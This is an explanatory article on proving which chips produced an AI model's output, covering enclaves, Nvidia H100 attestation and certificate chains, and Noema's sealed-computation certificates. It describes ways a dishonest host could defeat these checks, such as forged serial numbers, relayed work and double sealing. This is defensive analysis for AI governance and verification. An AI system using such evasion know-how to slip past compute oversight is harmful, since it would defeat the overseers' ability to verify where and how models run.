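# Binding AI inference to specific chips: what hardware identifiers can and cannot prove

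## What does it mean to tie an AI output to a particular chip?

Binding AI inference to hardware means producing evidence that links a particular output of an AI model to the physical chips that computed it. Inference means running a trained model, which turns an input, such as a question, into an answer through a very large number of multiplications and additions. For large models, most of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for the purpose, usually graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. The host is the organisation that operates the machines. The verifier is whoever checks the evidence, which could be a customer, an auditor or a government.

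Suppose a ministry in Norway sends a report to a host and asks for a summary. The summary comes back labelled as produced on one H100, with its serial number, in a data centre outside Oslo. The ministry can check almost none of this. The same model can run on an Intel processor or an Nvidia GPU, and a reader of the summary would not know which was used. The host can print the serial number under any text, including text from a machine in another country. It may not even have run the program the ministry is paying for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic problem of rented computing and files it under "veracity": a provider can pretend to run the customer's program, run something else and send back false results.

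Governments have a larger version of the ministry's problem. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI may be unusually hard to govern across borders because it is intangible and general-purpose. Anyone who holds a model can copy it, and the same copy can be used for harmless or harmful ends. Chips are easier to keep track of because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. They also matter to what AI can do, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress to growth in training computation. But a count of chips shows where computing power is, not how it is used. Identifiers might fill that gap if they let a government trace an output back to a chip on its list. Some researchers would build new hardware to do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie,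 2025) discusses security uses for an extra processor on the device that would make verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. Noema Research has proposed a cheaper approach that relies on a feature some data-centre chips already have.

### Enclaves and signed reports

That feature is the enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the core mechanism as an engine that encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. In the enclaves that Trask and colleagues describe, the chip makes a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software, including the cloud company's own,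 can read the key. This is how enclaves are designed to work, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave products.

Intel's and AMD's enclaves protect the central processor and its memory, but a large model does most of its arithmetic on an accelerator, which therefore needs protection too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to provide it: the accelerator can support enclave operation itself, or the processor's enclave can bridge to it. The H100 has its own support. Trask and colleagues ran a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an H100 enclave on Google's cloud and tested it against safety prompts that the model's owner was not supposed to see. They cite an earlier measurement that puts the computing overhead below 5%. Their pilot shows that protected inference is possible on this chip, but it was designed to keep the prompts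 and model secret, not to show which chip had answered.

A ministry several hundred kilometres away cannot see the enclave, so isolation alone gives it no assurance. It needs attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the device and lists the software or firmware it has loaded. (RAND uses the word more loosely, for technical assurances about a model's fairness or performance.) The signature traces back to a device identity key, a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that vouch for each chip's public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret leaks, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that the report came from a genuine chip.

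The report contains measurements of the software. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a piece of software when the machine loads it, and any change to the software changes the hash. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. From the hash alone, a verifier can know that the enclave runs some fixed program, but not which one. Trask and colleagues address this by building the software from public source code so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. They cannot do this for the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep the microcode and the secure processor's firmware closed, so the verifier has to trust the vendor for those. The trusted computing base consists of these layers and everything else that must behave correctly for the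 guarantee to hold.

A measurement also describes the software only at the moment it was loaded. If the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could change the code afterwards, and the signed report would still look valid. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login and support for keyboards and screens.

The signed report must also include a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends with its request. Otherwise, a host could obtain one good report and keep sending copies of it. Before releasing any data, the verifier can check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that every measurement matches the expected value.

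### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The host's line under the summary combines at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- The chip is genuine. Nvidia made it, and it is the individual chip that the host names. The evidence would be a signature over a fresh nonce, made with the chip's own key, and a manufacturer's certificate for that key. The serial number is not evidence, because dishonest software can report whatever number its author chooses. A host could also pass this test with a chip in another building that has never run the model.

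- The chip was present. It was attached to the machine that handled the request, while the machine was handling it. Here the verifier needs proof that the chip is genuine and, on top of that, a link between chip and machine. Trusted software on the machine has to put the challenge to the chip itself, over a connection that the host cannot quietly redirect to a chip elsewhere, and it has to record the time. If "present" also means present in Norway, the verifier needs evidence of location too, which an ordinary attestation does not supply. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025), a research note on enclaves in cloud data centres, considers two sources for it: matching the enclave's hardware to machines that a trusted cloud provider is known to own, or estimating roughly where the machine is.

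- The output used at most this chip. This is the at-most claim, and it is a negative: no hardware beyond a stated set contributed to the answer. No number of signatures from chips can establish that, since a chip can vouch for itself but not for the absence of others. The verifier needs a complete list of the hardware inside some boundary, and assurance that no help with this input crossed the boundary before the answer was final. The claim covers only the work on this one input. The model itself came out of training on other machines, and nobody pretends otherwise.

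- This chip did the work. This is the actual-use claim, and its evidence has to come from the computation, in the form of some record that connects operations on the chip with this input and this output. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, aims at exactly that. In its design the captured evidence can identify each forward pass (one run of an input through the model's layers) and attribute it to the hardware and time that processed it. The same design calls for air-gapping, physical monitoring, memory wiping and repeated computation on several different trusted systems, which gives some idea of the price.

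A chip that did the work must have been present, but the at-most claim and the actual-use claim do not imply each other. Suppose the machine outside Oslo contains one H100 and an ordinary processor, and the host has declared both. A small program on the processor could return a summary while the H100 sat idle, which would make the at-most claim true and the actual-use claim false. Or the H100 could do half the work and a chip in another country the other half. The actual-use claim would then be true and the at-most claim false. A host that wants to prove "this accelerator did the arithmetic, with no outside help" needs both claims.

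Which of the two matters more depends on who is asking. A ministry that requires domestic computing wants to rule out foreign machines and can accept some doubt about which domestic chip was used. An inspector who wants to know what a particular H100 computed that day learns little from an at-most claim.

None of the four claims concerns which model produced the answer. Separate research, including *TOPLOC*, addresses that question. *TOPLOC* takes compact fingerprints of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and uses them to detect whether a provider has swapped the model, altered the prompt or lowered the numerical precision. In its tests, the method detected every such change and raised no false alarms. It also works across different types of GPU, which helps a customer check that the right model ran but means the fingerprint cannot identify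 the chip that ran it.

### What Noema Research set out to prove

Noema's scheme, sealed computation, produces an inference certificate, a signed record that accompanies one output and links it to a time, a place and a set of chips. The scheme is meant to let a host prove that it generated the output during a given period, in a given region, using one unique chip, and under appropriate monitoring. For the monitoring, trusted software would examine the model's activations during the computation and estimate how far the model was drawing on particular capabilities, such as knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons.

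The certificates are groundwork for a consortium of hosts called the virtuality.network, whose members would agree to enforce guidance on the use of their models. This guidance can differ by region. Noema intended to run the first member host itself. It has proposed a protocol and argued for why it should work, but has given no test results for the sealing.

Because Noema relies on hosts joining voluntarily, it is designed to keep the burden on them small. Hosts do not have to publish their inference code, and their programs can still use the internet by default. The certificates should have almost no effect on performance, and a host has to add an extra interface only to programs it wants certificates for.

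The condition that the host's code is unpublished shapes Noema's whole design. In the kind of scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, a verifier trusts an enclave because somebody can read the source code of what runs there and match it to the measurements. If the host's inference program were open in this way, a verifier could in principle see from the code that the answer has to come from the GPU. In Noema, the host's program, called the workload, is closed to the verifier, so the verifier can't learn from even a correct measurement what it does. Noema therefore runs a separate open-source sealing program, called the embassy, next to the workload in the enclave. The embassy isolates the workload from the outside world while the workload answers, and it signs statements about the circumstances. The verifier has to trust the embassy and the system underneath it, but not the workload.

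In another arrangement for secret code, Trask and colleagues let a model's owner redact the sensitive parts of the inference code if the enclave restricts those parts to functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This gives the other side more to inspect than Noema does, and it also requires more of the host. Like Noema, *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes certificates from an enclave. Third parties can check these certificates, which cover lasting properties of datasets and models as well as temporary properties of a computation, such as its location or energy use.

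Noema's choice weakens what it can prove about the chip. Proving that a host generated an output using one unique chip requires proving that the chip was actually used. The sealing program observes only when the isolation began and ended, where the machine was, and which chips the enclave could access. These facts limit what the workload could have done but don't show what it did. Noema explicitly acknowledges this for chips, and claims only that the workload used at most the hardware the program found. So even if every part of the scheme works, the ministry in Norway gets proof only of that weaker claim, while the line under its summary asserted actual use.

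## Where does a chip's identity come from, and how can software check it?

The serial number under the ministry's summary probably came from the GPU's driver, the software that other programs use to control the chip. Any program on the machine can read the number through the driver. An H100 also has a cryptographic identity based on a secret key inside the silicon. People call both the chip's ID, but a remote verifier can check only the key.

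### Labels that the driver returns

Nvidia's driver comes with a management library that programs can call for information about a GPU. Nvidia's *Device Queries* lists more than a hundred of these calls. Most concern things like temperature, clock speed and free memory. A handful return identifiers, which do not all identify the same object.

Every chip of a given type has the same model name and architecture. The serial number belongs to the circuit board, which sometimes holds several GPUs, so one serial number can cover more than one chip. The UUID, or universally unique identifier, belongs to the GPU itself, and Nvidia describes it as immutable. But Nvidia's software can divide one GPU into several virtual slices, each with its own UUID, so there can be more UUIDs than chips. Other labels, such as the bus address or the GPU's number in the driver's list, identify only a position in the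 machine. Arch Linux's copy of the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, recommends using the UUID or bus address instead of the list number, because the order of the list can change.

Some GPUs have no readable serial number. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that GeForce boards, Nvidia's gaming line, returned "N/A" in every result they had found online. The user guessed that too many companies make these boards for their serial numbers to be reliable. This is only one person's survey, but it suggests that a scheme built on serial numbers would miss some hardware.

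Labels on data-centre chips can also be puzzling. In *GPU authenticity*, another thread on the forum, a buyer describes two second-hand H100s sold as the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. Both cards returned the device ID of the SXM5 version, a module for Nvidia's own server boards, and had unexpected warranty stickers. The cards looked fine otherwise, and the buyer could not tell from the labels whether they were counterfeit, refurbished or neither.

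Unlike that buyer, the ministry does not control the computer that reads the labels. The driver and its library run on the host's machine, and the host can replace either one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) loaded modified libraries in front of Nvidia's closed software to observe what that software did. A host could use a similar method to return a serial number of its choice to every program that requests one. Adding a nonce to the request would not help, because the modified library could copy the nonce into its reply, and nothing in the reply depends on a secret that only the chip has.

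### A key inside the chip

A signature solves this problem, because only the chip holds the private key that makes it, and Nvidia's certificates tie that key to a genuine chip.

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University have pieced together how this works on the H100. Nvidia publishes overviews but few details, so the researchers intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip, extracted real reports and certificates, and compared these with Nvidia's patents. Their account of what the verifier receives is therefore well grounded, but some of what they say about the inside of the chip is inferred. For example, in Nvidia's patents a security processor called SEC2 handles attestation, but in a talk Nvidia said a different processor does. The researchers argue that this discrepancy doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

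Nvidia gives each chip a different device identity key at the factory. Nobody can change the key later, and the researchers infer from the patents that only SEC2 can read it. Nvidia also issues a device identity certificate, which identifies the chip as a genuine Nvidia GPU.

Each time the GPU starts, unchangeable code on the chip runs first, checks Nvidia's signature on the initial firmware, and then starts that firmware. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. It signs a certificate for this new key with the device identity key, and signs its reports with the attestation key.

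The attestation key depends on the firmware as well as the chip, so the same chip will derive a different key if the host installs a different version of the measured firmware. To recognise a chip over several years, a verifier should record the chip's device identity certificate and treat the attestation key as temporary.

The H100 refuses to run GPU firmware that Nvidia has not signed. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia first authenticated GPU firmware on the V100, three generations earlier. But Nvidia has signed many firmware versions, including old ones with known flaws, so the verifier needs the measurements to see which version is running.

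The certificates form a chain of five:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The chip signs it with its device identity key.
2. The device identity certificate identifies the individual chip. An Nvidia provisioning authority signs it.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to that authority.
4. The model certificate sits between the provisioning authority and Nvidia's root.
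5. The root certificate is Nvidia's own, and it signs itself.

The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the other three, including the root. A host with a modified driver could forge a whole chain ending in its own root, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses a copy of Nvidia's that it already has. A forged chain then fails because it doesn't lead back to Nvidia's root.

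A valid chain can still contain a certificate that Nvidia has revoked, so the verifier checks the status of each certificate through an Nvidia online service. Nvidia can use this service to revoke the identity of a single chip, or of every chip that one provisioning authority has certified. For the switch trays in its server racks, Nvidia describes provisioning authorities at each manufacturing facility that certify devices directly. Someone who stole such an authority's key could create identities for devices that do not exist, and a revocation check would catch them only after Nvidia had discovered the theft.

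Once the chain passes, the verifier asks for the report. According to a user's outline in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the library and driver first pass a nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

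The report reaches the verifier through the same management library that returns the serial number. A dishonest host can withhold or corrupt the report, but any change to its contents invalidates the signature. So the verifier can accept the report from software it does not trust.

### What the verifier receives for one H100

Suppose the ministry checks the H100 outside Oslo with Nvidia's verification software. The software converts the report and the certificate checks into a list of named results, which Nvidia calls claims. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 for each GPU. The table shows the most relevant claims, with Nvidia's example values for the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

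| Field | What it contains | What the verifier compares it with | Could another H100 give the same value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The random number in the request | The number the verifier chose | Yes, if the verifier sends both chips the same number |
| Hardware model | The type of GPU | The verifier's own requirements | Yes |
| Driver version | For example, 550.90.07 | The version named in Nvidia's reference file | Yes |
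| VBIOS version | For example, 96.00.9F.00.01 | The version named in Nvidia's reference file | Yes |
| Measurement result | Whether the measured hashes match | Nvidia's published reference hashes | Yes |
| Secure boot and debugging | Whether each is on or off | The verifier's own requirements | Yes |
| Certificate status | Valid, expired, invalid or revoked | Nvidia's root certificate and revocation service | Yes |
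| Universal entity ID ("ueid") | A long number for this device | A number the verifier already has on record | No |

The measurement result takes the most work. The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS versions to fetch two signed files from Nvidia, called reference integrity manifests, which contain the expected hashes. It checks their signatures, then compares the hashes with the records in the report. If any hash does not match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

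A mismatch can occur without tampering. Some H100s have had a memory channel repaired, which changes their measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, driver versions before r550.127.05 do not recognise this change as legitimate, so an honest host with a repaired chip and an old driver can fail attestation. A government that treated every failure as a violation would wrongly accuse some hosts that had only delayed a driver update.

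A match shows that the chip runs known firmware in a known configuration, but any H100 with the same versions would give the same result. The universal entity ID is the only field in the table that identifies an individual chip. Intel (2026) publishes sample results from its own attestation service for two GPUs from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The results agree on every driver version, certificate status and test result, and differ only in a 48-digit entity ID. Without a record of which ID to expect, the ministry learns only that the host has access to some genuine H100.

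The ministry also has to decide who should do the checking. It can accept a signed result from Nvidia's online service, or it can obtain the raw report and run the comparison on its own computers. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* sets out that even the local check depends on Nvidia for the reference hashes and the revocation status of certificates. Nvidia also certifies the key. A verifier that distrusts Nvidia, or distrusts a government with power over Nvidia, therefore can't remove this dependence by running the check itself.

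### Is the serial number in the certificate?

The signed report apparently does not include the board's serial number. None of the three versions of Nvidia's list of claims includes it, and Gu and colleagues do not mention it in their description of the report. The first version of the list included the UUID, but the later two dropped it, and Nvidia does not say whether the UUID ever came from the signed report or just from the driver. Nvidia also does not explain how it derives the entity ID. So even if the H100 outside Oslo passes every test above, the ministry cannot tell from public documentation whether it is the chip whose serial number the host printed.

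Nvidia itself may be able to match a GPU's certificate to a serial number. The privacy notice for its attestation service says that Nvidia collects the device's unique identity and the certificates that identify the GPU. If the company also recorded which die went onto which board, it could make the match. It is unclear whether Nvidia keeps such records or would share them with a Norwegian ministry.

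A second route is for trusted software in an enclave to request the serial number from the driver and a signed report from the GPU at the same time, then sign a statement containing both. The driver runs inside the enclave, where the host cannot replace it undetected, and the driver and GPU encrypt the contents of their messages. This would give the serial number some support, but that support would depend on the driver reporting it correctly, because the chip's signature would not cover it. Gu and colleagues also found that the driver and GPU leave most of the bookkeeping data around their messages unencrypted, so a host could alter it to reorder, repeat or drop requests. They did not show that a host could forge an answer this way.

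Any such match can also go out of date, because the key is in the die and the serial number belongs to the board. The reply to the buyer of the second-hand H100s recommended attestation for authenticating the chips but warned that an SXM5 chip would still pass if somebody had removed it from its module and got it to work on a PCIe card. That would be difficult, but it shows that the signature authenticates only the silicon, so the buyer still has to judge everything soldered around it.

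The simplest way for a host to name a chip is to print its entity ID or a hash of its device identity certificate under the summary, instead of the serial number. The verifier could compare that value directly with the signed evidence. People would still need serial numbers to find a board on a shelf.

### Blackwell and larger machines

Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and its successors may differ internally. In Nvidia's driver code, they found that the H100's control processor appears to start SEC2, while from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can start the control processor instead. They take this as a sign that Nvidia is moving the early security checks into SEC2.

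The verifier's side has changed less. Intel's sample for Blackwell contains the same kinds of fields as Nvidia's list for the H100, and a single request can cover up to eight GPUs. The response gives one overall pass or fail, plus details for each device. Intel recommends using the overall result as the main check, which is sensible for a customer who only wants protected computing. To identify the chips, a verifier also has to read each GPU's entity ID.

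Other devices in large machines also have their own identities. In a GB200 NVL switch system, part of a Blackwell rack, Nvidia stores the private keys in several kinds of security hardware and provides each key with a certificate chain to an Nvidia authority. The ConnectX-8, a network card, has a comparable chain. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, two certificates in that chain contain hashes of the card's hardware configuration and firmware. These identities are useful to anyone who needs a complete list of the hardware in a machine, since a switch or network card can carry data to other chips.

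The switches may also partly link readable labels to signed evidence. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of identifiers, called PDIs, for the GPUs connected to a switch. The management library can also return a PDI for each GPU. If the two are the same number, a verifier could match the label that ordinary software reads from a GPU to an entry in the switch's evidence. Nvidia's documents do not make clear whether they are the same. The library's documentation expands PDI as "Per Device Identifier", while the attestation documents refer to a "physical data interface".

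### The processor's own identity

The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration. It contains no measurement of the sealing program, which runs on the central processor, so the verifier also needs a report from the processor's enclave. Intel therefore treats attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete. In the combined procedure it recommends, Intel's service checks the processor's evidence, passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and returns both sets of results in one signed document. Because the two pieces of evidence start out separate, returning the results in one document does not by itself show that the GPU is attached to that processor.

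The processor's part of Intel's sample has its own identifiers. The platform instance ID identifies an individual platform, which in a server can include more than one processor. The FMSPC is a code for the type of processor and platform, so many machines share it. The sample also contains several measurements of the enclave's software. As with Nvidia, a chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer.

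Intel's sample also shows that a machine can have a valid identity and still lack recent security fixes. It reports the processor's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories that apply to it, while both GPUs pass every test. The verifier still has to decide whether to trust the platform.

AMD's scheme resembles Nvidia's. Each processor derives a signing key from secrets in the chip and the versions of its security firmware, and AMD issues a certificate for that key. The report has a field for an identifier unique to the chip, but the machine's operator can configure the processor to leave it blank. A cloud company can also have reports signed with a key that AMD issues to the company, instead of each chip's own key. The signature then shows that a genuine AMD processor in that company's fleet produced the report, but not which one. This is reasonable for a cloud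 company that wants to keep the layout of its data centres private, but it is a problem for a verifier that wants to identify the exact machine.

Companies are still working out a common format for these combined results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes one for Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Without a common format, a verifier that deals with several hosts would need separate rules for each combination of vendor and cloud.

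### Accelerators without a key of their own

Some accelerators have no attestation, or have it switched off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a host can still use them by attaching them to the processor's enclave. One method uses features of the processor, or of the software that manages its virtual machines, to let only the enclave reach the accelerator. For example, the machine can reserve certain processor cores for the enclave and allow only those cores to run code that uses the accelerator. The other method treats an entire virtual machine as the enclave and places the accelerator inside it. This is simpler, but the verifier must trust the whole operating system and every service running on it.

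Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight". Data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, which makes some attacks possible. They also call for further protections on the accelerator, including memory encryption and a way to turn off its debugging features.

Their concern is secrecy, but the consequences for identity are worse. The enclave can control which programs reach the accelerator, but it can only read the accelerator's labels and has no way to challenge it to prove which chip it is. Even if the enclave's driver is uncompromised, a host with physical access could install a device that returns the right model name and serial number while passing the work to hardware somewhere else. The enclave would record those labels as reported, and its signature on them would be valid.

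Gu and colleagues review several attempts to protect accelerators that lack built-in support. Graviton needed changes to the GPU's command processor, which Nvidia's closed designs did not allow, so its developers could test it only in emulation. HIX instead changed the connection between processor and GPU, but it does not protect against physical attacks on that connection or on the GPU's memory. SAGE, which requires no new hardware, uses an Intel enclave as a local verifier to establish trust in software on the GPU after the machine has started. That could give a verifier some assurance about the code on an older GPU, but it does not give the GPU a manufacturer's certificate. To identify one such chip remotely, a verifier would need something else, such as a physical fingerprint or an inspector who had seen the chip and sealed it in place.

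## How can an enclave tie one output to the hardware inside it?

The signed reports from the processor and the H100 identify the machine outside Oslo, but neither report contains any reference to the ministry's summary. A host could collect both reports, send the document to a server in another country, and return that server's summary with the Oslo machine's reports, and every signature would be valid.

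Encrypting the document so that only the enclave can read it doesn't prevent this, because the program inside the enclave can pass the work on. For example, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes Talaria, a system that runs the operations that touch the customer's data in a protected environment and outsources other parts of the computation to the cloud in masked form, without exposing the data to the cloud. An answer can therefore depend on hardware outside the enclave even if no readable text ever leaves it.

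One approach is to sign a record for each response. In the draft specification *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), the inference program hashes the request and the response, then signs both hashes with a key held inside the enclave. According to the draft, the two hashes do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. The specification assumes that the program is honest, which is reasonable if the verifier can inspect it. In Noema's scheme, the host keeps its program secret, so the ministry has no basis for that assumption.

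Noema's sealed computation restricts the workload instead of trusting it. The sealing program cuts the workload off from the outside world before letting it read the input, and reconnects it only after it has fixed its answer. Ryoan, an earlier system that ran inside Intel enclaves, also confined secret code. As *Chiron* (2018) explains, Ryoan let a provider keep its code secret but required users to trust the sandbox around that code. Ryoan was designed to stop users' data from leaking out, whereas binding an output to a chip requires the sealing program to stop the workload from receiving answers from outside.

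### The protocol, step by step

The workload runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the system. The sealing program runs outside the container with operating-system privileges, so it can control the container's connections. Ordinary enclave software doesn't provide this control. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) reports that the widely used Confidential Containers project assumes that the code in a container will not leak data. The researchers had to add their own sandbox to confine training code they could not inspect.

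The ministry first encrypts its document so that opening it takes two keys. The workload holds one, and the sealing program holds the other and has published the matching public key in advance. The ministry adds a nonce and sends everything to the workload, which can't read the document with its key alone. If the ministry had used only the workload's key, the workload could have read the document on arrival, obtained a summary from the foreign server, and requested isolation afterwards.

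The ministry has to check that the second key belongs to the sealing program, because a host that substituted its own key could open the document anywhere. Noema does not spell out this check, but companies already do something similar. Cohere, an AI company, documents a service in which customer-side software checks evidence from the processor and the GPU before accepting the service's public key. The software then encrypts each request to that key, so that only an attested environment can decrypt it. Noema's scheme also requires the workload to be isolated first.

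The second key can't hide anything the host already knows. If the document is on the ministry's website, a foreign server could summarise it in advance and the host could load the summary into the workload before the seal closes. The same trick works if the ministry asks one of a few predictable questions. So the protocol works best for inputs the host could not have guessed.

Next, the workload requests isolation and the missing key from the sealing program. The sealing program closes every connection except the one between them, and only then releases the key. If it released the key first, the workload could fetch the foreign summary before the connections closed, and if it never closed them, the workload could do so at any time during the session without changing how the certificate looks. The sealing program also signs an opening statement containing the nonce, the time, the location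 and the system's measurements.

The untrusted workload has to request its own isolation, but the host gains nothing if the workload skips that request or the later one for reconnection. Without the first, the workload can't read the document, and without the second, the host's machine stays cut off. The ministry gets no certificate in either case.

With the document open, the workload writes the summary, gives the sealing program a hash of it and requests reconnection. The hash commits the workload to that exact text, because nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. Without the hash, the workload could write nonsense while isolated, wait for reconnection, and then send the ministry the foreign summary.

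The sealing program reconnects the workload and signs a closing statement, which contains the output hash, the nonce, the new time and location, and a second set of measurements. This statement is the ministry's only evidence that the answer was fixed before the workload could contact anyone. The workload then sends the ministry the summary and both statements.

The ministry has four things to check, and skipping any of them would allow a different kind of cheating:

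- It hashes the summary and compares the result with the hash in the closing statement. Otherwise, the host could attach a valid certificate to a different text.
- It checks that both statements contain its nonce. Otherwise, a host that receives the same question every week could keep returning the first week's answer and certificate.
- It compares the measurements with the expected values for the published software. Otherwise, the host could run an altered sealing program that signs the statements without isolating anything.
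- It verifies the signatures. Otherwise, the host could type out the whole certificate by hand.

### Sealing the same request twice

Noema's description omits one requirement, that the sealing program refuse to seal the workload twice for the same request. Without it, the workload could read the document in a first session, commit to a meaningless string and get reconnected. It could then send the document abroad, receive a summary, and begin a second session with the same encrypted document and nonce, this time committing to the foreign summary. The sealing program would sign two accurate statements about the second session, and the ministry would never see the statements from the first.

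An easy fix would be for the sealing program to create a new key for every request, release it once, delete it, and name it in both statements. The ministry would then accept only a certificate that names the key it had used. A second session would need a different key, so its certificate would fail the check. Noema calls the sealing program's key a "sealing session" key, which suggests that the design may be meant to work this way, but it does not specify how long a session lasts or whether the key can open more than one request.

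Single-use keys would also stop a workload from saving a key in one session and using it to open a later request before asking for isolation. But the ministry would have to fetch a new public key before each request.

### Which direction does the seal have to block?

Noema distinguishes three kinds of sealing. Inward sealing prevents information from reaching the workload during the session. Weak outward sealing prevents information from leaving during the session. Strong outward sealing also prevents the workload from later passing on what it read during the session. Noema suggests doing this by resetting the container's memory to a copy made just before the seal closed.

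Only inward sealing matters for binding an output to a chip. Suppose the workload could send messages but not receive them. It could leak the ministry's document to the foreign server, which could summarize it, but that summary could not enter the enclave before the workload had to commit to its own. The leak would be a serious breach of secrecy, but it would not change which hardware produced the committed text.

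Outward sealing is for people who care about that secrecy, such as a ministry with a confidential report, which would want the strong version. Noema also suggests outward sealing for studying a model's dangerous capabilities by having it work with sensitive knowledge. Ryoan again comes close, since according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) it restricts external input and output and resets every sandbox after each request.

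Conversations complicate this because, by the time the ministry asks a follow-up question, the workload has usually read the document and the first answer and then been back online. A foreign server could have analysed the document or drafted answers to likely follow-ups between the two questions. Inward sealing during the second session would not rule out that earlier work. The host would have to reset the workload's memory after the first session, or the ministry would have to accept that the second certificate covers only the work done on the new question.

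The inward seal also has to block all incoming data, including replies to the workload's own requests. This is stricter than Noema's brief suggestion for implementing it, which is to block all inbound connections to the container. Firewalls usually treat a reply as part of the connection that requested it, so if the sealing program blocked only new connections from outside, the workload could open an outbound connection and download the foreign summary as a reply. Most internet connections can't work without replies, so in practice the seal will probably block traffic in both directions. Noema's account of the protocol itself does describe complete isolation.

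The seal must also cover every route into the machine. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a server for protected inference that has six network adapters with eight ports in total. Four of the adapters are rated for 400 gigabits per second. A summary of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which one of these adapters could deliver in under a tenth of a microsecond. Even a brief gap in the seal could therefore let in a finished summary, because the answer is so small compared with the computation that produces it.

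### A sample certificate

Noema describes what the two statements should contain but has not published a format for them. The table shows what they might look like for the ministry's summary, using invented values. It includes the sealing key to prevent the double-sealing attack, and a request hash adapted from Tsyrulnikov's receipt.

| Field | Opening statement | Closing statement | What the ministry compares it with |
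|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 9c41…e07b | 9c41…e07b | The number it sent |
| Sealing key | 52d0…1fa8 | 52d0…1fa8 | The key it used for encryption |
| Request hash | a7e3…60c9 | a7e3…60c9 | A hash of the encrypted request it sent |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:14:02 UTC | 7 October 2026, 09:14:10 UTC | When it sent the request and received the reply |
| Location | Within 150 km of Oslo | Within 150 km of Oslo | The region it agreed with the host |
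| Processor | One Intel Xeon, platform ID 3b90…c415 | The same | The processor's signed report |
| Accelerator | One H100, entity ID 4871…2036 | The same | The GPU's signed report and the ID on record |
| Software measurements | 6f12…88d3 | 6f12…88d3 | Hashes of the published software |
| Output hash | None | d85c…47b2 | A hash of the summary it received |
| Signature | Made with the sealing program's key | Made with the sealing program's key | The public key linked to the processor's signed report |

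The two times show that the session lasted eight seconds, which is only an upper limit on how long the workload spent computing, since it could have been idle for seven of those seconds. The accelerator field likewise gives only an upper limit.

The sealing program creates its own signing key, so the ministry needs evidence that the key belongs to the program with the expected measurements. Tsyrulnikov describes how to provide this evidence on Intel processors. The program creates the key inside the enclave, computes a digest from the public key and some other session data, and places that digest in a 64-byte field of the processor's signed report. The verifier recomputes the digest and checks that it matches the one in the report. Without this step, a host could sign a false certificate with any key and attach a real report from another enclave.

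One signed report from the processor can support certificates for many answers, because the link between key and program remains valid while the program is running. A typical AIR receipt is smaller than a kilobyte. A sealed certificate contains two statements, so it would probably be about twice that size, not counting the hardware reports.

How far a reader can trust a receipt's fields depends heavily on which program signs them. Tsyrulnikov sorts the 18 possible fields of an AIR receipt by how a reader could confirm them. Twelve of them, including the time, are only as trustworthy as the inference program that signs the receipt. In Noema's scheme, the open-source sealing program signs instead of the host's inference program, so the ministry has better grounds to believe the time and the list of hardware.

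The AIR format cannot currently include the most important line in the table. It does not allow permanent device identifiers, which avoids the privacy problem of linking records through the hardware that produced them. It also leaves out GPU attestation and forbids anyone from presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. A certificate that binds an output to a chip would need a different format and would bring back the privacy problem, because anyone who collected enough certificates could work out which outputs came from the same H100.

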